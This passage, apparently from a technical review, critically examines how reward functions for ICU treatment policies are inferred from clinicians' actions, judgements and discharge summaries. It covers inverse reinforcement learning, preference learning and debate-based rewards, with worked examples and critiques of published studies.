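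The original formulation assumes that doctors always choose the best action. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised every reward for which this can be true. If $a_1$ is the action that doctors take, then for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for being in each state, $P_a$ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the value of each state if the doctors keep choosing treatments as they do now. The condition therefore means that no other treatment leads, on average, to more valuable states. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive it from the rule that the best action has the highest Q-value. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the doctor does,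 so it cancels and the comparison depends only on the next states.

The condition is very weak. Suppose there are only two states, MAP in range and MAP too low, and the doctors' treatment always makes the in-range state more likely than the alternative treatment does. The condition then reduces to $R_{\text{range}} \ge R_{\text{low}}$. Rewards of 1 and 0, 100 and −100, or 0 and 0 all satisfy this.

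Real doctors also disagree, which a single best action can't explain unless the options are exactly tied. Most clinical work therefore uses the *Boltzmann* choice model, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably doctors pick the better option. When $\beta$ is 0, they choose at random. If one of two treatments is worth one point more than the other, they choose it 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 95% of the time when $\beta$ is 3.

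Suppose that at a second hospital, 40% of doctors give another litre of fluid to patients like the invented one at hour four, and 60% give almost none. The litre raises the chance of a MAP in range from 60% to 80%. With one point for a MAP in range and a price $c$ for the litre, and ignoring everything after the next step, giving the fluid is worth $0.2-c$ more than withholding it. The model then requires

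$$\beta\,(0.2-c)=\log\frac{0.40}{0.60}\approx-0.41$$

The doctors behave as if each litre of fluid subtracted 0.61 points from the reward if $\beta$ is 1, or 0.24 points if $\beta$ is 10. Records of other situations, in which fluid has a larger or smaller effect on blood pressure, could determine this penalty relative to the point for MAP, provided that all the doctors share one reward and one $\beta$. The overall scale of the rewards would remain unknown, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

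The inferred penalty for giving the litre also depends on the model of how patients change. If the litre raises the chance only to 70%, the penalty at $\beta=1$ falls from 0.61 to 0.51. The calculation needs the effect that the doctors expected, which nobody recorded. The 40% may also reflect firm disagreement rather than indecision, since two groups of doctors with opposite views about fluid would produce the same split as a single group that finds the choice difficult.

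### Why many rewards fit the same records

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies Ng and Russell's condition, since it makes every treatment equally good. The first algorithms avoided this by choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. The Boltzmann model also excludes a zero reward, which would imply that doctors choose at random, but neither method identifies a unique reward.

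Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, is one reason that clinicians' treatments do not identify a single reward. Adding a potential $\Phi$ to the reward lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the Boltzmann probabilities also stay the same. Suppose we start with any reward that fits the records and add a potential of −2 times the lactate level, set to zero where the record ends. The new reward gives points for every fall in lactate, and it fits exactly as well as the old one. Researchers hoped to learn things like whether doctors were aiming to lower lactate, but they cannot tell from the doses which of the two rewards the doctors had in mind.

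A reward fitted to clinicians' choices may only restate their habits. Suppose doctors give norepinephrine whenever MAP drops below 65. A reward for keeping MAP in range would explain this, but so would a reward for giving norepinephrine whenever MAP is low. The two rewards favour the same treatment until a new drug becomes available. One such drug, 546C88, raised blood pressure but increased mortality. The first reward would have favoured it, while the second would still have favoured norepinephrine.

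More records of the same kind don't help identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that it remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. For a model closely related to the Boltzmann model, they show that the reward becomes identifiable if it has guided choices under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Two hospitals with different patients and drugs might provide such environments, but researchers would have to assume that their doctors want the same things.

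*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) makes the ambiguity explicit by estimating the whole set of rewards that fit the observed treatments and leaving the choice between them for later. This could be useful to a hospital. If every reward in the set penalizes giving fluid, that finding doesn't depend on which one an algorithm would have selected. But someone still has to choose one reward from the set before training a policy.

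### Goals and mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that doctors act nearly optimally, apart from random slips. If they also make systematic mistakes, researchers have to infer both what the doctors wanted and how well they pursued it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't separate the two. It models a person as a reward and a *planner*, which turns any reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

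Three such pairs fit any set of charts perfectly. In the first, the doctors want nothing and follow a fixed routine. In the second, their goal is to give exactly the recorded treatments. In the third, they want to avoid those treatments but always choose the option they want least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair of reward and planner doesn't rule out these absurd explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and the absurd pairs have some of the shortest programs. A sensible account of human goals and biases takes a longer program, and reversing both its reward and its planner gives an account of about the same length in which people want the opposite. The argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, but the conclusion would fail only for a contrived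 language. Choosing the right pair therefore requires an assumption about what people want or how they err, which can't come from the observations.

One such assumption, that doctors want their patients to live, is easy to accept and rules out the reversed reward, but harder cases remain. Suppose researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to charts from the years before NICE-SUGAR, when many doctors kept glucose in the normal range because they mistakenly believed it helped patients survive. If glucose is among the candidate rewards, the researchers will conclude that doctors valued normal glucose for its own sake. If survival is the only candidate and the patient model is correct, the best-fitting weight on survival will be negative, because the doctors kept choosing the treatment that led to more deaths.

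Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it unrealistic to expect a model of human choice to be fully accurate. Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume some form of noisy optimality, steady discounting and indifference to risk, and people depart from all three. Skalse and Abate point out that imitating doctors doesn't require knowing their true goals, so these errors matter more when the aim is to learn what doctors care about.

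Perera and colleagues make the missing assumption explicit by working with clinical experts to write rules for spotting poor treatment decisions before fitting any reward. One version scores each step by adding a point for each of three signs: a higher SOFA score, lactate that rises and ends above 2, and blood pressure that falls and ends below 65. If a step scores above the average for patients in similar states, the treatment counts as nonoptimal. The fitted reward must then rank policies that imitate such treatment below the others.

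This answers Armstrong and Mindermann, but the rule is itself a surrogate reward, so its faults carry over to the inferred reward. In the invented patient's first four hours, lactate fell and blood pressure rose, but the rule gives that step one point because norepinephrine raised her SOFA score. If similar patients averaged less than one point, the rule would count her doctors' decision to start the drug as an error.

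### Ventilation and sedation

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, tried to infer what doctors weigh when they take patients off a ventilator. Leaving a patient on it too long brings complications and costs, while taking them off too early may mean reinserting the breathing tube. From the Boston database, they selected adults who had spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator and were successfully discharged from hospital, then kept the 707 admissions in which the sedative was propofol. Because they excluded patients who died, they could not infer from these records how doctors weigh the risk of death.

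At each ten-minute step, the doctors could have the patient on or off the ventilator and give one of four levels of propofol, for a total of eight possible actions. The reward was a weighted sum of seven terms based on guidelines from a Philadelphia hospital, and only the weights were unknown. Yu and colleagues first tried a method that compares the average course of treatment under the doctors with that under a candidate policy, but it did not converge. They then used a Bayesian version, which starts with all weights equally plausible and moves randomly through possible sets of weights, favouring those under which the Boltzmann model makes the doctors' actions likely.

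They trained on 566 of the 707 admissions and tested the learned policy on the other 141 by counting how often it chose the same action as the doctors. For comparison, they also trained policies with equal weights and with three sets of random weights, one of which is shown here.

| Term in the reward | Inferred weight | Equal weights | A random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity in range | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
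| Sharp changes in those signs (penalty) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Staying off it | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Being off it with poor oxygen readings (penalty) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Staying on it | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Going back on it (penalty) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Same action as the doctors | 53.9% | 53.5% | 23.5% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors give priority to keeping vital signs stable and limiting time on the ventilator. But equal weights, which give no goal priority, matched the doctors' actions almost as often. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is tiny for 141 admissions, and Yu and colleagues call it surprising that such different weights perform alike.

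The weights matter, since the random sets did much worse, possibly because of the sign of one term. Yu and colleagues describe the sixth term as a penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator, but their printed formula adds it to the reward. The results fit the formula better than the description. All three random sets gave staying off the ventilator more weight than staying on it, and the resulting policies agreed with the doctors about ventilation less than half the time. If the formula is right, the largest inferred weight reflects that patients in these records were usually on a ventilator, and it is little evidence of what doctors dislike.

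The overall match also makes the method look better than it is. The inferred policy agreed with the doctors about ventilation 99.7% of the time, but the test records average more than 1,000 steps per admission. If a patient went on the ventilator once and came off it once, a rule that always left the ventilator as it was would be wrong about twice, and so would agree with the doctors about 99.8% of the time. For sedation, which doctors change more often, the match was 54.2%.

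Yu and colleagues also divided the test records by how well the treatment had gone. The inferred reward described the more successful treatment less well. The inferred policy matched 63.4% of sedative doses for patients who needed the tube more than once, but only 44.5% for those who came off the ventilator successfully at the first attempt, whose treatment they regard as expert.

### Weights on diagnostic criteria for sepsis

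*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) later applied the same Bayesian approach to fluid and vasopressors, using one-hour steps and 14,012 patients from the Boston database, 14.5% of whom died. The algorithm adjusted the weights on SOFA and lactate during training, whereas Raghu's team had fixed them by hand.

They began with three pairs of measurements. The SOFA pair is the full score and quick SOFA, a short bedside version. The shock pair is MAP and lactate. They found the third pair by using a decision tree to identify the measurements most closely linked to death, which were the oxygen pressure in arterial blood and the prothrombin time, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Using the pairs alone and in every combination gave seven rewards.

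| Measurements in the reward | Estimated return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA pair | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| Shock pair | −0.180 | 17.2% |
| Oxygen and clotting | −0.025 | 14.7% |
| SOFA and shock pairs | 0.029 | 14.1% |
| SOFA pair, oxygen and clotting | 0.037 | 13.9% |
| Shock pair, oxygen and clotting | 0.231 | 11.3% |
| All six | 0.155 | 12.2% |
| Clinicians | −0.029 | 14.5% |

The mortality figures were estimated, not observed. Taken at face value, they imply that the best variant would save about three patients in every hundred. Yu and Huang estimated Q-values for the doctors' actions from 80% of the data. In the remaining 20%, they labelled each state by whether the patient eventually died, grouped the states by Q-value, and calculated the mortality in each group. Groups with higher Q-values had lower mortality, which gave a curve relating the two. They then estimated each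 learned policy's return by off-policy evaluation and read the corresponding mortality off the curve.

The curve relating Q-values to mortality compares different patients rather than different treatments. Patients whose measurements are about to improve have high Q-values and also tend to live, partly because they are less ill. The curve therefore doesn't show that a policy with a higher return would lower other patients' mortality. The same kind of individual-level evidence proved misleading in the trials of blood pressure and glucose.

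The conversion from return to mortality is uncertain. A return of −0.025 maps to a higher mortality than a return of −0.029, which is impossible on a single curve where mortality falls as return rises, so mortality differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean little. Each variant also has its own reward, but the clinicians have only one return. The shock pair did worse than the clinicians, and oxygen and clotting did no better than them, so it is odd that combining them all produced the best variant. Some of that variant's lead may be luck, because it was picked from seven.

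The article shows less about what doctors want than its method would lead readers to expect. It doesn't list the fitted weights, so readers can't tell whether the reward penalises a rise in lactate or a longer prothrombin time. The printed formulas count both as positive, so the reward penalises them only if their weights are negative. The decision tree selected oxygen and clotting as goals because they predicted death, not because doctors' behaviour suggested them.

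### Preferences over "what if" outcomes

Doctors usually choose a treatment for what they expect it to do. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, build this into the reward, which becomes a weighted sum of predicted outcomes:

$$R(h_t,a_t)=w\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{t+1}[a_t]\mid h_t\right]$$

Here $h_t$ is the patient's whole history, and $Y_{t+1}[a_t]$ is the set of measurements at the next step if the doctor chooses treatment $a_t$. In the paper's example, a cancer drug shrinks a tumour but causes side effects. If the fitted weight on tumour size is larger than the weight on side effects, the doctor is treating aggressively.

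The method, counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning, first trains a network to predict what each treatment would do, including treatments the patient didn't receive. The training corrects for the fact that doctors choose treatments in response to how a patient has been doing. The algorithm then starts with initial reward weights, finds the best policy for them, and uses the network to predict the outcomes of this policy. If these differ from the outcomes under the doctors, it changes the weights and repeats the process.

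Bica and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated patients whose doctors put a weight of −0.3 on tumour size and −0.7 on side effects. Over ten runs, their method recovered the weights better than the alternatives, and its policy chose the same action as the simulated doctors 81.8% of the time. A version that used only the patient's current state failed to recover the weights and matched 62.5% of actions. The test provides stronger evidence than a match with real doctors, because the true reward was known. But the simulated doctors were maximising a weighted sum of the two outcomes, so the test can't show what happens when doctors do something else.

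They also used real data from 6,631 intensive care patients who had received antibiotics. Temperature received the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count, which agrees with medical guidelines, and the policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' actions. The weights seem to describe fairly well when doctors give antibiotics, but they are a poor account of why. Doctors treat fever with antibiotics because it may signal an infection that could kill the patient. If paracetamol had been among the actions, a policy trained on these weights might have preferred it, since it lowers temperature faster.

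The predictions also require that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Bica and colleagues state this assumption, but it is hard to believe in intensive care.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that doctors know things the records omit. They ask how much hidden information it would take to make the doctors' decisions look optimal. In their example, treatment A suits patients with low blood pressure and treatment B suits everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but the database doesn't record it, then under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning B appears better and a quarter of the decisions appear to be mistakes.

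Benac and colleagues inferred rewards from the treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care, where each hour doctors gave fluid, a vasopressor, both or neither. When the reward was the same for every patient, the algorithm matched 55% of the doctors' decisions if it was given only the time, and only 63% if it was also given all 14 clinical variables. The match rose to 89% when they let the reward vary from patient to patient, with a penalty to keep the variations small.

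That last figure doesn't show how well the algorithm predicts decisions, because the algorithm fitted each patient's adjustment to the same decisions it then matched. The size of the adjustments is more informative. They were less than half as large with the full record as with time alone, so the recorded variables account for part of what doctors respond to. The remaining adjustments could reflect bedside observations that nobody recorded, but they would also absorb differences between doctors. Benac and colleagues attribute them to missing information because they chose to trust the doctors.

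### What else a dose expresses

Even a complete chart would include decisions that had little to do with what anyone thought was best for the patient. The examples in the table are invented, but the pressures they illustrate are common in hospitals.

| Reason for the choice | Example | What the fitted reward might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Doctors give 30 mL/kg of fluid because the guideline suggests it | A bonus for early fluid, even if they doubt that it helps |
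| Habit | A doctor starts every patient on the same dose of norepinephrine | Indifference to how patients differ |
| Staffing | A short-handed night team leaves patients on ventilators until morning | A bonus for ventilation at night |
| Caution about liability | A doctor continues an antibiotic that is probably unnecessary | An exaggerated fear of infection |
| The family's wishes | Doctors stop vasopressors after talking to relatives | A preference for low blood pressure |

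Yu and colleagues blamed the failure of their first method on the length of stay and the number of times the tube went in or out, which depend on a shortage of beds and on doctors' personal preferences as well as on the patient. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) adds payment and experience to these influences. For the same patient, doctors may favour referral to a cardiologist when the insurer pays for each service, and reject it under a contract that pays for results. The records show the same refusal whether an experienced doctor rejects a diabetes drug because the patient's potassium is too high or a novice nurse practitioner rejects it because it is unfamiliar.

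Protocols also limit what can be inferred. If every doctor gives the same volume of fluid, the records contain no examples of the alternative, and nobody can work out what trade-off would have changed their minds. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026) says that clinical inverse reinforcement learning requires enough coverage of expert decisions, near-optimal clinicians and a coherent reward. The last two requirements are a reason to learn from preferences between patients' courses instead of from doctors' actions, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* does with preferences drawn from clinical narratives.

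### Describing practice

An inferred reward can still be a useful summary of what doctors do. Bica and colleagues propose using it to audit decisions, check that policies are sensible and find variation in practice. They don't claim that doctors calculate weighted sums. If the weights imply that one intensive care unit accepts much more fluid than another for the same rise in blood pressure, someone should investigate the difference. It might be due to a local protocol, sicker patients or different beliefs about fluid, and the weights aren't enough to tell which.

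Large adjustments in the calculations by Benac and colleagues suggest that the records leave out much of what guided treatment. In that case, researchers should be wary of any policy learned from those records, whatever its reward.

Variation in clinicians' choices can sometimes be seen without defining a reward. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) look for a small number of clinical situations in which doctors make very different choices, and trace what happened after each choice. Clinicians can inspect a short list of these situations more easily than a network that recommends a dose for every state. The list also shows where the records contain alternative treatments to compare, though sicker patients may still have received one treatment more often than the other.

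## Can clinicians' judgements supply the reward instead of their actions?

A doctor who gives a third litre of fluid because the protocol calls for it may decide the next morning that it was a mistake, but the chart doesn't record that judgement. Researchers can ask clinicians to review patients' courses and judge how well each one went, or which of two went better, instead of inferring a goal from the doses.

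If the reward is learned from doctors' judgements, they no longer have to act almost optimally for the method to work. A team may treat two similar patients in the same week, one smoothly and the other with a late diagnosis and ten days of avoidable dialysis. A method that learns from actions counts both courses as examples of what the team wanted. But the doctors would rank the second below the first, and an algorithm can learn from that ranking.

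### Learning from comparisons

The usual way to turn comparisons into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers course $A$ to course $B$ as

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

where $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the returns of the two courses. This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to whole courses instead of single treatments.

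Suppose the reward is one point for each four-hour step with MAP in range, minus an unknown price $c$ for each litre of fluid. Patient A was in range for five steps and received six litres, while patient B was in range for four steps and received two. Seven out of ten clinicians think that B's course went better. The model then requires

$$(4-2c)-(5-6c)=\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85$$

which gives a price of about 0.46 points per litre. To work out such a price from doctors' doses, researchers also had to guess how much the doctors expected the fluid to raise blood pressure. They don't need that guess here, because the clinicians are judging what happened. With a neural network in place of a single price, the algorithm adjusts the network until the recorded judgements are as likely as possible.

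Comparisons can also distinguish between some rewards that doses can't. Adding a potential of −2 times the lactate, set to zero at the end, leaves the best treatment unchanged but raises each patient's return by twice the lactate on arrival. A patient who arrived with a lactate of 6 would gain 8 more points than one who arrived with 2, and clinicians' rankings would soon contradict this advantage for sicker patients.

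The drawback is that the two courses belong to different people. B may have done better because B was less ill to begin with.

### From discharge summaries to a reward

Asking intensivists to compare thousands of courses of treatment would be slow and expensive. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Daniel Tan and colleagues at the National University of Singapore instead used discharge summaries, which hospital doctors write for every patient to describe the illness, treatment and outcome.

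The study used 25,370 intensive care stays from the newer version of the Boston database. All the patients had sepsis, and 15% died. The charts run from 24 hours before the diagnosis to 48 hours after it, in the usual four-hour steps with 25 possible actions. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the narrative parts of each summary, along with the patient's first SOFA score, length of stay and dialysis status, and then scored the course.

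| Score | Course |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid collapse, possibly with something that could have been changed |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting damage, or with only comfort care ahead |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The model also rated from 0 to 1 how informative each summary was about the treatment of sepsis, and its ratings may have been too high. In the example Tan and colleagues print, a patient with low blood pressure and low blood sugar went to a coronary care unit, briefly needed norepinephrine and received two stents. The printed excerpt doesn't mention an infection, yet the model rated the summary 0.82.

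Three clinicians, all co-authors, independently scored 150 of the summaries on the same scales. On average, two clinicians gave a course the same score 73.6% of the time, and the model matched a clinician 72.2% of the time. Scores differed by more than one point in 1.1% of comparisons between the model and a clinician and in 0.2% of those between clinicians. Agreement on relevance was weaker, and the model and a clinician gave the same rating about half the time.

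The model therefore applies this scale about as consistently as doctors do. Part of that agreement is easy to achieve, though, because the summary makes clear whether the patient died, which alone narrows the choice to two or three scores. The clinicians were also using definitions they had been given, so their scores can't show whether they would have ranked the same courses in the same order without those definitions.

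Tan and colleagues paired courses with different scores and trained a small neural network to assign a reward to each combination of state and treatment. A course's return is the sum of its rewards. Training pushes the higher-scored course in each pair towards the higher return, and by a wider margin when the scores are further apart. Pairs count for more when the gap in scores is wide and both summaries are relevant. For example, two courses scored 5 and 3, with relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.5, get a weight of 2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.9.

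A score from 1 to 5 can provide at most 2.3 bits of information per patient, compared with about 0.6 bits for survival in this cohort. The score provides less than this maximum because most patients scored 4 or 5. The network still has to divide each patient's single score among up to eighteen steps. Like the predictor of death that Peng and colleagues used, the network can do this by learning which measurements are typical of patients who recover.

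Before training a policy, Tan and colleagues passed each step's reward through tanh, as Raghu's team did with changes in lactate. They note that this preserves the order of the rewards, which is true for single steps but not for whole courses of treatment. With a scaling constant of 1, a course with step rewards of 3, 0 and 0 totals 3 before the change and about 1.0 after it, while a course with three rewards of 0.8 totals 2.4 before and about 2.0 after. An algorithm could then favour a course that the original comparisons had ranked lower.

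In patients held back from training, the learned reward rose with the score, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Its returns had a correlation of −0.57 with death in hospital. The mortality reward reached −0.64, which is about the strongest rank correlation possible when 15% of patients die, so −0.57 is a good result for a network that receives only measurements and doses, with no information about who died. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and repeated the procedure, the relation with patients' outcomes almost disappeared.

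Its correlation with where patients went after hospital was 0.59, compared with 0.41 for the mortality reward. This is less impressive because the summaries usually give the destination, and the language model was instructed to treat going home as a sign of good recovery.

### Comparison with mortality and SOFA-lactate rewards

Tan and colleagues then trained one policy on each reward, using the same algorithm and settings. Each policy's estimated return is in the units of its own reward, so they couldn't compare the policies by return. Instead, they measured how far the doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations, averaged over the patient's course, and asked whether patients did worse when their doctors departed further from the policy. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and four signs of severity at the start.

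The table shows how much each outcome changes when the distance from the policy grows by one standard deviation. Support-free days are days in the first week that a patient is alive without vasopressors, ventilation or dialysis. Shock counts as resolved once a patient has gone twelve hours with a MAP of at least 65 and no vasopressor. The last column is for a policy that picks doses at random.

| Outcome | Narrative reward | Mortality reward | SOFA-lactate reward | Random doses |
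|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | | | | |
| Odds of death in hospital | ×1.62 | ×1.65 | ×1.65 | ×0.99 |
| Support-free days | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 | +5.1 | +5.4 | −4.2 |
| Fluid per step (mL) | +61 | +18 | +17 | +15 |
| **Amsterdam** | | | | |
| Odds of death in hospital | ×1.72 | ×1.79 | ×1.82 | ×1.27 |
| Support-free days | −0.59 | −0.52 | −0.47 | +0.04 |
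| Hours until shock resolved | +5.6 | +4.4 | +4.2 | −3.3 |
| Fluid per step (mL) | +50 | +18 | +22 | +2 |

The three trained policies are practically tied on deaths. Agreement with the narrative policy is associated with better results for support-free days, shock and fluid than agreement with the other two. Tan and colleagues conclude that narratives capture aspects of recovery that survival leaves out. They add that frequent feedback can't fully explain the better results, because a reward based on NEWS2, a bedside score of vital signs, also gives feedback at every step and did worse on most outcomes.

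The pattern held in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, which is good evidence that the reward isn't specific to Boston. Tan and colleagues used a version of the reward that relies only on measurements available in both databases, and they didn't refit it. They retrained the policies on the Amsterdam records, so this tested the reward but not the Boston policy.

But these comparisons favour any policy that recommends low doses. If a policy were never to give either treatment, a patient's distance from it would be the average dose level the doctors chose. Patients further from it would, by definition, receive more fluid. They would also tend to have fewer days free of vasopressors and a longer time in shock, since being on a vasopressor counts as shock. And they would die more often, because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. Jeter and colleagues had already found that the same policy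 could outscore clinicians under a quite different method of evaluation.

The narrative policy favours minimal treatment for patients with lower SOFA scores, and moderate fluid with some use of vasopressors for the rest. The adjustment for severity covers only the start of the chart, so it doesn't account for a patient who gets worse on the second day and needs norepinephrine. The doctors then move away from a low-dose policy just as the patient's prospects decline.

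The random policy should have been a check on this. Tan and colleagues describe its associations as weak or inconsistent, but in Boston patients recovered from shock 4.2 hours sooner for each standard deviation further from random doses. A likely reason is that untreated patients sit in a corner of the five-by-five grid of doses. They are 3.2 levels away from a random choice on average, compared with 1.9 for a patient on middling doses of both treatments. If distance from random dosing can predict a difference this large, the narrative policy's 2.7-hour advantage over the mortality policy is weak evidence that its recommendations are better. Tan and colleagues say that the associations they found don't establish cause.

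The learned reward may have the same bias. It penalises higher doses of both treatments in patients with a SOFA score below 5. Those doses may have been unnecessary, or the patients who received them may have been sicker than their scores suggested and done badly for that reason. The patients' summaries would look much the same in either case.

### What the scores value

Both the doctors who write summaries and the people who score the summaries know how the case ended. A reward can use hindsight, and the mortality reward relies on it entirely. Hindsight is a problem only if the score is meant to measure the quality of treatment, because bad luck then makes a sound decision look poor. Also, the treating team writes the summary, and few doctors would record in it that they gave too much fluid.

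The definitions in the table are mostly about outcomes. The definition of a score of 1 includes things that could have been changed, but the model is instructed to focus on how abrupt the death was, not on whether anyone could have prevented it. The language model therefore grades outcomes on a finer scale than alive or dead, with only a little judgement of the care itself.

That scale ranks every survivor above every patient who dies. A patient who leaves hospital with catastrophic, irreversible brain damage scores 3, and one who dies after a long illness with comfort care scores 2. Many patients would reverse that order. A plan for hospice also counts strongly towards a score of 3, so a patient who dies in a hospice two days after discharge may outrank one who dies on the ward.

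The spacing of the scores also matters, because training treats every one-point gap as equal. If the learned return rose evenly with the score, a policy that moved three patients from partial to good recovery could offset the death by prolonged decline of a fourth who would otherwise have recovered well. The reward has no separate penalty for death to prevent this. That exchange comes from how the categories are numbered, and nobody asked the three clinicians about it, though some people might accept it.

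The invented patient died about three weeks after leaving intensive care and would not have been in the study, because Tan and colleagues required a discharge summary within 14 days.

### Judging a decision before the outcome is known

A judge who sees only what was known at the time can't be swayed by how the case ended. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) built a reward along these lines in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, though they did so to train policies whose decisions doctors could check.

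At each step, two programs hold a debate. One argues for the dose that the new policy recommends, and the other for the dose that a conventionally trained policy would give. They take turns revealing items from the patient's chart, such as a lactate reading or the patient's age, until they have shown six of the 44. A judge, which is another neural network, sees only those six items and scores how well they justify each dose. The new policy earns 5 points if its dose wins, loses 5 if it doesn't, and gets nothing for a tie. This debate reward $r^d$ is mixed with an ordinary reward $r^e$ for survival and SOFA:

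$$r=(1-\lambda)\,r^e+\lambda\,r^d$$

The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, where the debate has no influence, to 1, where only the debate counts. In records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a higher weight made the judge favour the policy's decisions more often but lowered estimated survival.

The judge picked the right dose in 65% of test cases when it saw six random facts, and in nearly 90% when a program chose six facts to support that dose. Sukovic and Radanovic then trained opponents to argue for the wrong dose. The judge's accuracy fell to 38% when the program defending the right dose had never faced an opponent. It stayed at about 85% when the program had trained by debating, presumably because such programs had learned to choose facts that are hard to explain away.

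Sukovic and Radanovic paired each recorded treatment with a random alternative and assumed, without asking any clinicians, that a human judge would prefer the treatment the patient's doctors had given. The trained judge therefore learned what doctors usually do, so this method still infers the reward from actions, and habit and protocol influence it in the same way. The random alternative is also often absurd, such as the highest dose of vasopressor for a stable patient, which makes the doctors' choice easier to recognise.

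If real clinicians were the judges, the method would reward decisions they find convincing, which can still be wrong. For example, before OPTPRESS found more deaths with a higher MAP target, clinicians could reasonably have argued for giving more norepinephrine to an older patient with a history of high blood pressure and a MAP of 66.

### Intensivists' preferences in ventilation

VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues described in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026, recommends ventilator settings and learns from both recorded courses and practising intensivists' preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), by Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, sets out the results. Of the 4,296 adults in the study, Lee and colleagues used 3,002 to develop the system and tested it on the others,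 283 at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic, where the group was much larger. Both figures come from a weighted comparison of past patients, none of whom had been assigned to VentPilot-guided treatment. Nonalgorithmic points out that doctors may agree with the algorithm more often when a patient is easy to manage. Such patients would come off the ventilator sooner under almost any sensible settings, and weighting can correct only for recorded differences.

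Lee and colleagues also estimated the return that VentPilot's policy would earn, using fitted Q-evaluation, a form of off-policy evaluation that learns the policy's Q-values from the records. The policy scored higher than the clinicians. The scores are in units of the study's own reward and don't directly measure days on a ventilator. If the intensivists' preferences are part of that reward, some of the policy's advantage may come from following those preferences more consistently than doctors at the bedside do. Neither result separates what the preferences contributed from what the algorithm would have learned without them.

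## How much does the choice of reward change the recommended treatment?

Researchers can measure the effect of the reward by training the same algorithm twice on the same records and changing only the reward. A few intensive care studies have done roughly this, and in most of them the recommended doses changed, sometimes a great deal. It is much harder to tell which reward led to better treatment.

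### Pain relief with and without survival

The largest of these studies concerns pain relief and sedation. Too little medication leaves patients in pain, and too much can be fatal. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used 47,144 stays by 30,087 adults from the newer version of the Boston database. Their policies choose hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative (propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine). The reward is

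$$r_t = -\frac{w_p}{T}\,\frac{p_t}{p_{\max}} - w_m\,\mathbb{1}[t=T-1]\,m$$

Here $p_t$ is the patient's reported pain in hour $t$, $p_{\max}$ is the top of the pain scale and $T$ is the length of the stay in hours. The last term applies only in the final hour, and $m$ is 1 if the patient died by 30 days after discharge and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $w_m$ to zero for a pain-only policy and to ten times $w_p$ for a joint policy.

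Without discounting, the joint policy's reward penalizes a death as much as ten whole stays at the highest pain score. With the discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a death at the end of a five-day stay has 30% of its full weight when valued from the start of the stay. Pain during the stay is also discounted, but less, so the ratio falls from ten to about five. *medR* calls the choice of such weights in clinical work largely ad hoc.

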